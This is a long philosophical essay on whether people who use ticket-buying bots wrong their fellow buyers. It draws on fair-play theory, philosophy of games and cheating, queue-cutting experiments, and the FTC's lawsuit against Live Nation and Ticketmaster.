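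This fits the complaints people make about queue-jumpers. A woman who bought her ticket by hand might sit next to the man at the concert and learn how he got his. She couldn't say she had lost anything because of him, except perhaps a slightly better seat. But she could say, "I waited for an hour, and you let me wait while you skipped the queue." She would be speaking on her own behalf, because someone who never tried to buy a ticket couldn't say this.

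It also gives the man something to apologise for beyond getting a ticket. He relied on the other buyers' patience while exempting himself from the rule they were following. He might owe more to the person who lost her seat, such as the ticket or what it was worth to her, because she lost something as well as being treated unfairly.

John and Millum's remarks on equality support the wider claim. They think that a queue shows that everyone in it has equal standing, and they quote the geographer Stuart Corbridge on government offices in rural eastern India. Poor women there would wait for hours, sometimes in the sun or rain and sometimes without lunch for fear of losing their place, while local political bosses stormed straight in to see the official. The bosses treated every woman in the queue as someone who could be kept waiting, including any whom the official would not have seen that day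 anyway. The man with the software acts less publicly, and most of the other buyers will never know that he passed them, but like the bosses he acts as if the rule applied only to other people.

A man who buys one ticket for himself could wrong 999 people in the same way that a man who talks all the way through a film wrongs everyone in the cinema, since each person has only a small complaint. Counting all the other buyers as wronged also makes the wrongness of his conduct depend less on luck than it did on Cornell's view. He owed them the same restraint whether he was 40th or 500th, and he could know that before he pressed the button.

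The number may still be smaller than 999. One of the others may have waited her turn only because her own program crashed that morning. She lost a ticket, like 899 other people, and the hall may have served her exactly as it served them. But she can't complain that the man took advantage of her restraint.

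## Buying as a contest with rules: who is cheated

Under the principle of fair play, buyers are partners, but they are also rivals when 1,000 of them want 100 tickets. MacRae (2023) contrasts cooperative ethics, whose norms are meant to produce outcomes in which everyone wins, with the adversarial ethics of competitors. Rivals owe each other much less than partners do. A tennis player may hit every ball to her opponent's weak side and hope that he tires, but she may not call his shots out when they land in.

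If a ticket sale is a contest, a buyer who uses a bot may have cheated the other buyers. People who lose to bots often use the word "cheated", and US senators have used it of scalpers. But using a bot may also be something that experienced competitors expect of one another, like shirt-pulling in football.

### Suits on playing by the rules

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known definition of a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Playing a game, he wrote, is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The quickest way for a golfer to get her ball into the hole is to carry it there. The rules forbid that, and she accepts them because there would be no golf without them.

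Suits thought it followed that nobody can win a game by breaking its rules. Someone who drops the ball into the hole by hand hasn't won at golf, because he wasn't playing it. Philosophers call this view formalism. Suits distinguished the cheat, who wants to win but ignores the rules, from the trifler, who keeps to the rules but doesn't care about winning.

Buying a ticket fits this picture badly. Hardly anyone takes part in a sale for fun, and the ticket is worth having outside the game. A chess player's title becomes worthless if his opponents find out that he cheated, since all it meant was that he had won at chess. But the man who broke the seller's rules still has a seat as good as anyone else's, so the woman who missed out would take little comfort in being told that he didn't really win.

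A race with prize money is a closer comparison. If a runner takes a bus for part of the course and collects the prize, the runner-up has an obvious complaint, because the prize was for the fastest runner and she was the fastest. But the hall uses speed or luck only to divide up seats that it can't give to everyone, and a random draw takes no skill. So a fellow buyer can complain only that she and the man entered on the same terms and he didn't keep to them, not that she deserved to win.

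### Tactical fouls and the ethos of a game

Formalism also implies that hardly anyone has ever played football, because players commit fouls in almost every match and, on this view, nobody is playing once a rule is broken. Fred D'Agostino raised this kind of objection in "The Ethos of Games" (1981). He argued that a game has both a rulebook and an ethos, the unofficial conventions that settle how people apply the rules in practice. In basketball, players and referees overlook much of the physical contact that the written rules forbid, partly because it makes for a better game. A move can therefore break the rules and still be acceptable to the players.

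Ticket queues have an ethos too. *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014) summarises Leon Mann's study of about 10,000 people who queued for football tickets at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in 1967. Some had formed shift systems, in which one person could hold up to four places while the others were away. Of the 95 people interviewed nearest the front, 39% belonged to a shift system, but 46% reported hostile reactions to people who tried to push in. People in the queue accepted exceptions to first come, first served for those who shared the waiting, but not for those who hadn't waited.

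The usual example of an accepted breach is the tactical foul. A defender who has lost the ball near the halfway line grabs an attacker's shirt to stop him running at the goal. He breaks the rule on purpose and gains by it. The referee shows him a yellow card and gives the other team a free kick. The attacker may be annoyed, but he would probably have done the same. Even Suits allowed for such fouls, noting that taking a fixed penalty can be good tactics, as in ice hockey, because the rules that define the game also provide for the penalty.

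According to *The Strategic Foul and Contract Law* (Imbrišević, 2018), defenders of strategic fouls appeal to the ethos of the game, while critics think that deliberately breaking a rule for an advantage is wrong, spoils the game or is a form of cheating. The disagreement is sharpest when the foul decides the match. In the last minute of extra time in a 2010 World Cup quarter-final, Luis Suárez of Uruguay stopped a Ghanaian shot on the goal line with his hands. The referee sent him off and gave Ghana a penalty kick, which Ghana missed, and Uruguay won the shoot-out. Many Ghanaians still feel cheated, although Ghana received everything the rules provide.

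The man with the software would have trouble defending his purchase as a tactical foul, because the two differ in three ways. A defender fouls in front of the referee and expects a penalty, whereas the man succeeds only if the hall doesn't notice. The free kick goes to the team that was fouled, but if the hall cancels the man's ticket, the person he displaced may get nothing, since sellers don't usually promise a cancelled seat to the next person in line. And both football teams know that the other may foul and can do it themselves, while many ticket buyers couldn't run the software if they wanted to.

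Some philosophers of sport think a fixed penalty leaves players free to break the rule and accept the penalty. That may be true of the yellow card but not of the hall's penalty, because a seller that takes back the whole ticket isn't offering to let buyers use software for a fee. A charge for each page request, like the one in Ticketmaster's earlier terms, looks more like such an offer, but the money goes to Ticketmaster and doesn't help the other buyers.

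The ethos defence also requires a convention that ticket buyers share. Professional resellers may well think of bots as a normal tool of the trade, but most fans, who are also competing for tickets, don't.

### Green's definition of cheating

Green (2004), in *Cheating*, tries to distinguish cheating from related wrongs such as stealing, deceiving, disobeying and breaking a promise. On his account, the rule a cheat breaks must be prescriptive and mandatory, regulate an activity rather than define it, and govern people's conduct rather than the decisions of a judge or official. The rule must also be fair and evenly enforced, and the cheat must break it to gain an advantage over someone with whom he is in a cooperative, rule-governed relationship.

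The hall's ban is the right kind of rule. It is an order rather than advice, and it applies to buyers, unlike a rule about how the hall's staff should draw names. It also regulates buying without defining it, because a person who buys with software has still bought a ticket. A sale differs most from Suits's games in this respect, since moving a bishop sideways isn't a way of playing chess at all.

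The ban is reasonably fair, at least for buyers who can manage without software. It isn't fair to a blind buyer if the hall offers her no alternative to a visual puzzle. Under Green's definition, she doesn't cheat by getting past the puzzle, which seems correct.

It is less certain that the hall enforces the ban evenly. The hall will catch some programs and miss others, but a referee who misses half the handballs in a match is still even-handed if he would punish either team for the ones he sees. Enforcement would be uneven if the hall knowingly let some buyers break the ban and punished others for the same thing.

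The man knew that with ten buyers for each seat, getting to the front was an advantage over other people, even if he says he intended none and only wanted to hear the music. He paid the hall its full price, so he gained nothing at its expense. If he cheated anyone, he cheated the other buyers. Someone who avoided a booking fee by breaking a rule that protects the seller would have cheated the hall instead.

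The cooperative relationship is the weakest element when strangers buy online. Chess players agree to play each other, and the yacht owners in *Clarke v Dunraven* at least knew whom they were racing. Ticket buyers never meet, and the man could again say that he dealt only with the hall.

Green can't require people to know each other, though, because he applies his definition to tax evasion and insider trading. A person who buys shares on an exchange doesn't know who is selling them. Physical queues also show that strangers can cooperate. In *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line*, Fagundes (2017) notes that scholars usually explain informal order by close-knit groups, whose members can punish rule-breakers. Yet people in a line keep order even though they will probably never see each other again. Fagundes explains this by saying that people tend to be "strong reciprocators" rather than selfish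 maximisers. Strong reciprocators cooperate with people who cooperate and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't. He thinks this accounts for people's patience in line and their disproportionate anger at anyone who cuts in.

But people on a pavement can see that the others are waiting, while online buyers know it only if the seller has told them how the sale works. The principle of fair play has the same difficulty, and treating buyers as rivals in a contest doesn't remove it, because even rivals must be doing something together before one can cheat another. If buyers do have the relationship that Green requires, his definition makes the fellow buyers' complaint more specific, namely that the man broke a rule that bound them all in order to get ahead of them.

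### Carr's poker table

The man's other possible defence is that business has a looser morality than private life. Albert Carr made the classic case for this in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", a 1968 *Harvard Business Review* article that compared business to poker. Poker players hide their strength and mislead one another about their cards, and nobody thinks worse of them for it, because everyone expects it. Carr thought that executives who bluff in a negotiation are in the same position and should not be judged by the standards of friendship or family life.

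Carr defended deception only when the rules of the game allow it. He called a player who marks the cards or keeps an ace up his sleeve a crook, and said that the others may throw him out of the game. He even disapproved of players who stay within the rules but try to get their opponents drunk. The man might say that a sale with ten buyers for every seat is poker too, but the hall's rules don't allow software, so he is closer to the player with the hidden ace than to the one who bluffs.

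A defence based on fouls would suit him better, since a foul is by definition against the rules. The philosopher Surprenant has asked whether the idea of a "professional" foul might apply to business. If it does, it should apply on the same conditions as in sport, where the foul is committed openly and the other side is compensated, for example with a free kick. The man hid what he did, and the other buyers received no compensation.

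A more basic objection to the comparison with poker is that fellow buyers are consumers who never agreed to play. Executives choose their careers, get paid for taking part and learn the customs of their trade, but a woman buying a ticket for her daughter's birthday has done none of this. Carr's argument works only among people who know what game they are in, so it can't excuse what a player does to someone outside the game.

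This is a good objection to Carr, but it overstates the case, because the woman is competing. She knows that seats are scarce, has her card ready, and hopes other people will be slower. But she hasn't agreed to a contest of software, just as a boxer who agrees to be punched hasn't agreed to let his opponent put a horseshoe in his glove. She agreed to the contest the hall announced, and her complaint is that the man was playing a different one.

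Carr's view might be right about two resellers who both run bots. Each knows what the other does for a living, and neither could credibly complain if the other's program was faster.

### If most buyers used bots

An ethos can change. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 buyers start using equally good software. Each of them then has about an 11% chance of a ticket, and the 100 people who still click by hand have no chance. The 900 can't complain about one another, and they may say that bots are now how people buy tickets and that the other 100 should catch up.

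When many leading professional cyclists took banned drugs, some of them similarly argued that doping had become part of the sport. But a rider who stayed clean had trained and entered under the written rules, and what the dopers accepted among themselves couldn't invalidate his complaint. In the same way, if the man owes it to his fellow buyers not to use software, 900 of them can release him from his obligation to them, but not from his obligation to the other 100.

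A custom can remove a claim only if the people who hold the claim know about the custom, accept it, and are able to take part in it. Putting up with a custom doesn't count as accepting it. A tourist who expects pickpockets and carries little cash hasn't agreed to let anyone rob her. If only programmers can follow a custom, it gives them an advantage but doesn't remove anyone else's claim.

Suppose every phone came with a free program that bought tickets, and everyone knew it. All 1,000 buyers would again have a 10% chance. A buyer who insisted on clicking by hand would be like someone who goes to an auction and refuses to bid. She would have little reason to complain about the other buyers, even if the hall had never got round to removing its ban on such programs.

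The first buyers to use bots take tickets from people who trust the ban. They can't excuse themselves by pointing to a custom of ignoring the ban, because there was no such custom until they had broken it often enough to create one.

At many airports, people let a traveller cut in line if her flight is about to leave. Allon and Hanany (2012), in *Cutting in Line*, used game theory to study when self-interested people would tolerate this. In their model, each person decides whether to cut in and whether to let others do so. If people queue together only once, the only stable rule is first come, first served, because nobody gains by letting a stranger in. People who queue together repeatedly can sustain a custom of letting urgent people through, since everyone will be in a hurry some day.

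White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, give the condition for such a custom, assuming that everyone takes equally long to serve:

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ l/(h − l) × 1/(α(1 − α))

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much people care about future queues, *h* is how bad a minute's wait is for someone in a hurry, *l* is how bad it is for everyone else, and α is the share of people in a hurry. Suppose half the people are in a hurry and waiting is five times as bad for them. The right-hand side is then 1/4 × 4, or 1, and the custom can survive if δ is at least 0.5. If waiting is only 20% worse for them, the right-hand side is 5 × 4, or 20, and δ must be at least 0.95.

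A bot user offers the other buyers no such bargain. His need for a ticket is much like theirs, he will probably never be in a sale with them again, and if he is, he doesn't intend to let them go ahead of him. Allon and Hanany mention lines for a limited-time show among those where people aggressively refuse to let anyone cut in.

### What people in queues object to

The best evidence about what people in a queue treat as an offence comes from experiments in which researchers pushed in. In the spring of 1978, Stanley Milgram's graduate students intruded on 129 lines at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. Milgram and colleagues published the results in 1986 as "Response to Intrusion into Waiting Lines". According to Dean's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, the intruder stepped in between the third and fourth person, said in a neutral voice, "Excuse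 me, I'd like to get in here", and faced forward. He left after a minute, or sooner if someone told him off.

The researchers sent either one or two intruders. Sometimes they also placed one or two "buffers" directly behind the intruder. The buffers were team members who posed as ordinary people in line and didn't react.

Someone objected in about half of the lines. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, people used physical action, from a tap on the shoulder to pushing the intruder out, in 10% of lines. They objected aloud in 21% and with dirty looks or gestures in 15%. The table gives the share of people in each position who objected.

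| Intruders | Buffers | Just ahead of the intruder | 1st behind | 2nd behind | 3rd behind | 4th behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22.7% | 36.4% | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 12.5% | buffer | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% | buffer | buffer | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 21.7% | 86.9% | 43.5% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | buffer | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | buffer | buffer | 15% | 11.8% |

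An intruder delays everyone behind him equally, but the person directly behind him was by far the most likely to object. People further back mostly kept quiet, even when the buffers in front of them did nothing. Some people ahead of the intruder objected, although he did not delay them. With one intruder and no buffers, the person just ahead of him objected more often (5 of 22) than the second person behind him (2 of 14), though these numbers are small. Milgram and colleagues concluded that "cost alone cannot account for all our results".

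The number of intruders may not fully explain the jump in objections when there were two. *Milgram's Drawing Power of Crowds*, which reanalyses the experiment using Milgram's papers at Yale, shows that 18 of the 23 trials with two intruders and no buffer took place at the ticket counter in Grand Central, while the trials with one intruder and no buffer were spread over eight places. People with a train to catch may be quicker to object.

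A later experiment at Grand Central separated breaking the rule from causing delay more cleanly. Schmitt, Dubé and Leclerc (1992) sent someone into the line directly in front of the person they were watching, 30 times in each of four conditions. When the newcomer was an intruder, 37% of people objected if they were last in line, and 60% did if two others were behind them. When the newcomer acted like a friend of somebody further ahead, those figures fell to 10% and 13%. The delay was the same, but a friend seemed to have an excuse. People also objected more when others were behind them, even though that didn't add to their own wait. Perhaps they felt that they were speaking for the others too.

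Concert-goers seem to react similarly. *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that fans waiting for a U2 concert were as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead.

### Judging cases of line-cutting

Other researchers have asked people to judge line-cutting instead of provoking them with it. White and colleagues showed American adults cartoons of children lining up for a snack, in which one child had a reason to go to the front. One girl, for example, already had her snack and wanted a napkin. After exclusions for failed attention checks, one study had 48 participants and another had 200.

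Researchers tested whether people judge cutting in line by "virtual bargaining", which means imagining what everyone in the line would agree to if they negotiated. They compared this with a simpler rule of thumb, that anyone who waits should get the reward. Participants were much less willing to let a child cut in if it would get her a snack. They also considered how long a child had already waited and how much the child had received. In one case, a boy had waited his full turn and then found half his cookies crushed.

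A model that combined the imagined bargain with the rule of thumb had a correlation above 0.9 with the average judgments, though the researchers had fitted it to the same data. In the first study, the rule of thumb alone predicted judgments much better than the bargaining model alone. So the study supports the simple idea about cost and reward more than the idea that people imagine a negotiation. White and colleagues also found large differences between individuals.

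By the rule of thumb, the man did wrong if the hall serves people in order of arrival, because he took the reward without the wait. The rule is less useful for a random draw, where waiting earns nothing. There, asking what would happen if everyone did the same may come closer to how people judge. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, gave 301 people a selection from 25 scenarios about cutting in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. In one, a customer has dropped his spoon, and in another, a diabetic urgently needs sugar. Participants estimated how much cutting in would help or hurt various people, and how things would go if everyone in that situation did it. Their estimates of what would happen if everyone did it were the most closely related to whether they thought cutting in was acceptable.

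*Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research, describes a similar result for a new kind of fishing hook, which does no harm if a few people use it but empties the lake if many do. Software in a ticket draw is like the hook because it helps the man only if most people don't use it. The same test gives a more favorable result for a blind buyer who uses software to get past a visual puzzle and then takes her turn, because if every blind buyer did that, nobody would lose anything they had a fair claim to.

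### What an objection can show

These studies are good evidence that people in a queue care about more than their own wait. They object to some delays and not others, and some object even when they have lost nothing. That fits the view that the man wronged others besides the person who missed out on a ticket because of him.

But an objection doesn't prove that the person objecting was wronged. Someone ahead of the intruder who tells him that the line starts further back may be complaining on her own behalf or standing up for the people behind her, as a passer-by might. Milgram's students recorded that people objected, but we can't tell from that which they were doing. Awad and colleagues call their work descriptive ethics, a study of what people think is wrong and not of what is wrong. People in a queue could all be mistaken, as they would be if they objected to a disabled person using a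 priority lane.

Silence also doesn't show that someone has no complaint or has waived it. In about half of the lines, people let Milgram's intruders in without even a dirty look. Dean lists some of Milgram's explanations, such as that anyone who confronts an intruder may lose her own place, and that people find it hard to act together when they are all facing the same way. Online buyers have even less chance to object, since they can't see who has got in front of them.

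Whose permission people seek may be more revealing. Milgram's intruders spoke to the people in line, not to the ticket clerk. In an experiment by Felix Oberholzer-Gee (2006), which Allon and Hanany describe, strangers offered people in queues up to $10 to let them in. Most people agreed, and more did when the offer was higher, but only a small minority took the money. They acted as if they could give their place away but not quite sell it, and nobody asked the management. The man who jumped from 500th place would have needed the same permission from the 499 people ahead of him.

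## When the seller permits, sells or ignores rule-breaking

Suppose the hall had given the man permission to use his software. If the hall is the only party he could have wronged, nobody should then have a complaint, just as nobody has a complaint about a debt the creditor has forgiven. If the other buyers could still complain, he must have owed them something too.

A seller can change a rule for everyone, or it can excuse one person from a rule that still binds the rest. A chess federation may abolish castling from next season, but an arbiter can't let one player castle illegally in the middle of a game. Excusing one person is a better test, because once a rule has changed for everyone, nobody is breaking it, and the lack of complaints shows little about who held a claim before.

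If the losing buyers still have a complaint when the seller permits, sells or ignores rule-breaking, it may also be a complaint about the seller. If a referee lets a football team play with twelve men, the other team can be furious with him without blaming the twelfth man, who may not have known there were too many players. So we have to ask both whether the losing buyers can complain and about whom.

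### An exception announced before the sale

Suppose the hall announces a week ahead that it will sell 20 of its 100 seats for an extra $50 and hold a lottery for the rest. Twenty people pay, so the other 980 compete for 80 seats, and each has a chance of about 8.2% instead of 10%. This drop is roughly twenty times what each of them would lose to one man with software.

Yet the 20 people who paid did not wrong anyone, whether we judge them by contract, fair play or the ethics of contests. They broke no promise to the hall, did not exempt themselves from a rule that others were obeying, and did not cheat in the contest that the hall announced.

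John and Millum compare a shopper who cuts in front of someone with a full cart and a shopper who goes to the express checkout. In both cases, the person with the full cart arrived first and is served later, but only the shopper who cuts in makes her angry. John and Millum argue that the express checkout also makes her wait longer, though it may not seem to, because the shop could have put that cashier on a checkout she was allowed to use. Still, people in her position don't seem to feel wronged by the express shopper or by the shop's managers.

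An announced exception can still be unjust. If a visa office sold half its appointments to the highest bidders, poor applicants would have a serious complaint against the office, but hardly one against an applicant who paid the official price. The announcement also has to reach people before they spend their morning waiting. They would learn little from a clause deep in the terms about "priority access for selected customers".

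### Permission granted in secret

Suppose the hall bans software, but ten minutes into the sale a manager privately tells the man that he may use it. The man may be the manager's cousin, or he may have paid $50. If his only duty came from his promise to the hall, the manager's permission releases him from it. Nicolas Cornell's view has the same result, since the man breaks no promise that could wrong a third party.

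On the principle of fair play, the manager's message does not free him from the rule. He still gets to the front because the other 999 are clicking by hand, and they lose exactly what they would have lost without the message. Hart allowed officials to enforce the rules of a scheme, but he thought members owed their obedience to one another, so an official can't waive it. The contest view leads to the same conclusion, because a runner who takes the bus with a steward's private permission has still cheated the people who ran.

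Some exceptions made on the spot are fine. When an airline agent calls forward passengers whose flight is about to close, the rest of the line usually accepts it, because the agent's power to make exceptions is part of the system they joined. A hall could claim the same power by announcing "no software without our permission". But an agent who calls forward his cousin abuses a power he holds for the benefit of the whole line, and so does the manager who helps his own cousin.

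The other buyers can have a complaint against the man as well as the hall. Suppose that in one case he reasonably assumes every buyer has received the manager's message, and in another the message ends with "please keep this to yourself". The hall treats the other buyers equally badly in both cases, but most people would blame the man only in the second, where he knows the others are still holding back. A sceptic could reply that he is only helping the hall to deceive them, but helping to deceive people also wrongs them.

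The FTC makes a similar argument about the BOTS Act in its lawsuit against Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. The defendants argued that buyers do not "circumvent" a control if the seller allows what they do. The FTC's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) answers that the Act protects the limits a seller has posted, even if the seller secretly applies different limits to favoured customers. The agency argues that Congress knew how to make permission a defence, because a copyright statute forbids circumvention only "without the authority of the copyright owner", and the BOTS Act has no such words. The FTC adds that the Act exists to give people a fair chance at tickets, and that Congress did not intend sellers to judge their own or others' compliance.

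This is one side's reading of one statute, and it can't show what buyers owe each other morally. But it applies the waiver test to the law. If the Act protected only sellers, a seller's secret consent ought to be a good defence.

### A posted rule that the hall does not enforce

In another version of the sale, the hall posts its ban, knows that 50 buyers use software at every sale, and does nothing because it earns fees when they resell their tickets. The hall hasn't given anyone permission, and its silence doesn't necessarily amount to consent. But because it knows about the software and profits from it, it can hardly complain that the 50 buyers have wronged it.

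If the 50 buyers could have wronged only the hall, and the hall was content, then they wronged nobody. That is very hard to believe, because they took tickets by breaking a posted rule that the losers obeyed. A defender of the contract view can say that the losers were wronged, but only by the hall, which misled them. The hall did mislead them, but the 50 knew this and relied on it, since their software would have been of little use if everyone had stopped believing in the ban.

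So fair play gives the losers a complaint about both. The contest view has a problem here, because on Green's definition, breaking a rule is cheating only if officials enforce the rule fairly and evenly. Suppose this hall cancels an ordinary fan's second ticket and ignores a broker's two-hundredth. Its enforcement is grossly uneven, so on Green's definition the broker isn't cheating. This seems backwards, because the condition makes sense as a protection for the fan, whom the hall has singled out for punishment, but it shouldn't protect the people who benefit from uneven enforcement.

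A rule can lose its force if everyone knows that nobody enforces it. If all the drivers on a motorway go slightly over the limit and the police ignore it, a driver has no complaint when somebody overtakes her at the usual speed. In the hall's sale, however, only the 50 know that the rule isn't enforced.

### A rule withdrawn halfway

Suppose the hall serves people in order of arrival, and after selling 50 tickets it announces that software is now allowed. Fifty people from far back in the line have programs ready and take the remaining seats within seconds. The buyers in places 51 to 100 lose tickets they were about to get.

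They have no good complaint about the people who overtook them. The hall had released everyone from the promise, the scheme no longer required anyone to hold back, and the contest now allowed software. These reasons would not excuse the man if he had started his program before the announcement, because the others were still bound when he broke the ban.

The three views differ more about the hall. Under its contract, the hall may owe the 51st buyer nothing, particularly if it reserved the right to change its terms at any time. Fair play gives her a stronger case, because she followed the rule for half an hour on the understanding that it would govern the whole sale, and the hall cancelled it just as her turn was coming. The contest view suggests a remedy. If marathon organisers announced at the halfway point that bicycles were allowed, the cyclists wouldn't be cheats, but few people would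 accept the result, and the organisers ought to run the race again. In a ticket sale, that would mean cancelling the last 50 orders, which is hard on buyers who did only what the hall had said they could.

The hall might have had a good reason for the change. If its test for human buyers was locking out blind people, it should have dropped the test at once, but it could still have paused the sale and kept everyone's place in line.

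### The hall's freedom and its commitment

The other buyers have a complaint against the hall in every version except the one where it announced the exception. The natural reply is that the hall owns the seats. It could have auctioned them or given all 100 to its friends, so it seems odd that anyone can object when it lets a man using software have one.

Wall defends this freedom in a dispute about resale in *How Secondary Sites Misuse Antitrust to Protect their Scalping Business*, an essay published by Live Nation. He argues that a concert ticket is a revocable licence, much like an airline ticket, so an artist may forbid its resale. He writes that every business has the prerogative "to set the prices and terms on which they will do business".

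That is a good argument for letting sellers choose their terms, but a poor one for letting them depart from terms they have announced. A woman who owns a cake may eat it or give it to either of her two nephews. But if she tells them it will go to whichever of them tidies the garden better, and one spends his afternoon on it and does the better job, she wrongs him by giving the cake to the other, even though it was hers and he paid her nothing.

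John and Millum reach the same conclusion about queues. They think a person's place in a queue has no moral importance in itself, but they argue that an allocator who sets up a scheme takes on an obligation to respect its rules, because the allocator has made a commitment to the candidates. They cite Frances Kamm, who holds that giving a resource to a line-jumper is wrong because it breaks a commitment to someone who was ahead of him.

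John and Millum leave open whether the commitment matters directly or because it is wasteful to create expectations and then disappoint them. The difference affects who holds a claim. If a broken commitment matters directly, the hall owes it to each buyer to keep its rules, but if the only problem is waste, the hall may have acted badly without wronging any buyer in particular. The nephew's case supports the direct view, because he would expect an apology, and general regret about wasted gardening would not be enough.

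This freedom also belongs only to the owner. Wall stresses that artists set resale rules and that Ticketmaster follows their instructions. Live Nation's lawyers likewise write in *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that event organisers set the purchase limits. A ticketing company therefore has no freedom of its own to waive an organiser's limit, and if it ignored the limit, it would be disregarding the organiser's freedom.

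How much a seller owes buyers depends on what it told them. A notice that bans software is mainly an instruction to buyers, but "Everyone gets one turn" describes how the sale works, and Ticketmaster's statement that nobody can skip its queue is close to a guarantee. If the seller did its best and one program got through, most buyers would forgive it, since they know that no website is perfect. If it was careless, they have a stronger complaint. If it knew that the ban was a sham and left the notice up, it deceived everyone who took the notice seriously, including buyers who got tickets and buyers too far back in the queue to have had a chance.

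### The FTC's case against Live Nation and Ticketmaster

On 18 September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster in a federal court in California over fees that customers saw only late in the checkout and over purchase limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the FTC accused Ticketmaster of falsely claiming to impose strict limits while coordinating with brokers who got round them.

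The FTC alleges that the company posted ticket limits but knowingly let brokers break them. One notice read "There is a strict eight (8) ticket limit for this event". According to the agency, ordinary fans kept to such limits while brokers used large numbers of accounts to buy thousands of tickets to a single event, and a senior executive admitted that the company turned a "blind eye" to this "as a matter of policy". An internal analysis allegedly estimated that stopping the brokers would reduce revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars. PYMNTS puts the alleged fees from this resale business at about $3.7 billion between 2019 and 2024.

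Live Nation denies the allegations. In its January 2026 motion, it points to its investment in security measures, says the complaint identifies nothing false or misleading about its limits, and describes the BOTS Act as a law meant to help companies like Ticketmaster. It also notes that Ticketmaster "reserve[s] the right to cancel" orders that exceed a limit. Ticketmaster doesn't promise to use that right, but a fan who reads that a limit is "strict" would reasonably expect it to do so against brokers it knows about.

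According to the FTC, Live Nation also argued that the limits made no difference to customers because they had nowhere else to buy. The agency answered that fans who knew the truth might have chosen not to waste their time, and that those who lost out had paid hundreds of millions of dollars more for tickets that others had bought over the limit. Whatever its legal merit, Live Nation's argument is a weak moral defence, because people with only one place to buy still have reason to object if the seller misleads them about their chances.

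Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*, reports a better argument from the company's October answer. A seller with no purchase limits and no defences against bots would face no liability under the Act, so punishing sellers whose limits fail may encourage them to drop the limits. That could leave fans worse off. If 50 people get round a ban, everyone else still has some chance of a ticket, but without a ban, 100 people with unbeatable software would take every seat. However, the argument is strongest for a seller that tries to enforce its limits and admits that it sometimes fails, whereas the FTC alleges that Ticketmaster knew about the brokers and helped them.

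The judge tentatively refused to dismiss the suit in February 2026 (Kim, 2026, *Live Nation Fights Uphill To Nix FTC Suit Over Ticket Scalping*) and confirmed that decision on 28 September. Atkins (2026), in *Live Nation Can't Ditch FTC's Ticket Scalping Case*, reports that the judge found it plausible that Ticketmaster had not enforced its own resale policies. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, a court assumes that the allegations are true, so the judge did not rule on whether they are. Houghton (2026), in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, quotes Ticketmaster as saying that the suit is "misguided and will ultimately fail".

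By late November, the FTC and the states had asked the judge to strike 10 of Live Nation's 12 remaining defences, according to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026). The plaintiffs want a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation has asked for October 2028.

An FTC win would not by itself show that Ticketmaster wronged any particular fan. The agency can prove deception without showing that anyone was actually misled, as long as it shows that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them.

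### Suits by disappointed buyers

Fans' own complaints about a badly run sale have had less success. In 2022, tens of thousands of people could not complete their ticket orders for Taylor Swift's Eras tour. A group of fans sued, and Bloomberg Government's *Live Nation, Ticketmaster Fail to Escape Taylor Swift Fans' Suit* (2025) reports that Judge George Wu dismissed their fraud and negligence claims in November 2025, after giving them several chances to amend their complaint. He let them pursue their claim that the company had monopolised ticketing.

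The dismissed fraud and negligence claims come closest to saying that the company told fans the sale would be fair, and it wasn't. A dismissal can depend on how lawyers worded a complaint, so the ruling does not show that the company owed these fans nothing. But their surviving claims concern market power, and a fan who got her ticket without trouble could make much the same claims if the monopoly had raised the ticket's price.

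Courts also find overcharges easier to measure than lost chances. In the separate antitrust suit brought by a group of states, a jury found in April 2026 that fans had paid $1.72 too much per ticket on average, which Houghton notes is automatically tripled to $5.16. The loss in the hall's sale is of a similar size but harder to prove. If a ticket is worth $100 more to each buyer than its price, and 50 people with software cut everyone else's chance from 10% to 5.3%, each of the other 950 loses about $4.74 on average. Together they lose $4,500, but each person's share is too small to justify a lawsuit, which is one reason to have a public agency that can sue.

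### Causing the hall to fail its buyers

If fans have a complaint against the seller, they may seem not to need one against the buyer who used the software. Live Nation and a ticket broker, both sued by the FTC, have each tried to shift blame in this way. Live Nation argues, among other defences, that independent scalpers caused any harm. *FTC Says Live Nation Can't Duck Suit By Blaming Scalpers* (Bolado, 2026) reports the agency's reply that the company can't escape the suit by blaming people it doesn't name. The broker, Key Investment Group, argued that Ticketmaster had approved its business, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Scrutinizes Ticketmaster Efforts to Stop Resale Bots* (2025), but a Maryland court refused to dismiss the case.

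Neither excuse works morally, because two people can wrong the same person. If a hotel porter leaves the back door open for a thief in return for a share of what is stolen, both have wronged the guests.

The answer is less clear when the hall is innocent. Suppose a baker has promised his last birthday cake to a girl. A man who knows this poses as her uncle, collects the cake and eats it. The baker has broken his promise through no fault of his own. The man lied only to the baker and promised the girl nothing, but most people would say that he wronged her. It seems that a person can wrong someone by knowingly making another person break a promise to her.

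If the hall promised its buyers a sale without software, the man with the software did something similar by making the hall break that promise. This argument rests on the hall's promise to the other buyers, whereas Cornell's starts from the man's promise to the hall. It also helps to answer Scott Hershovitz's worry that too many people would count as wronged. The buyer who lied to his employer and stayed home to buy a ticket did not make the hall break its word to anyone, and the hall promised nothing to the brother whom a disappointed fan snaps at that evening.

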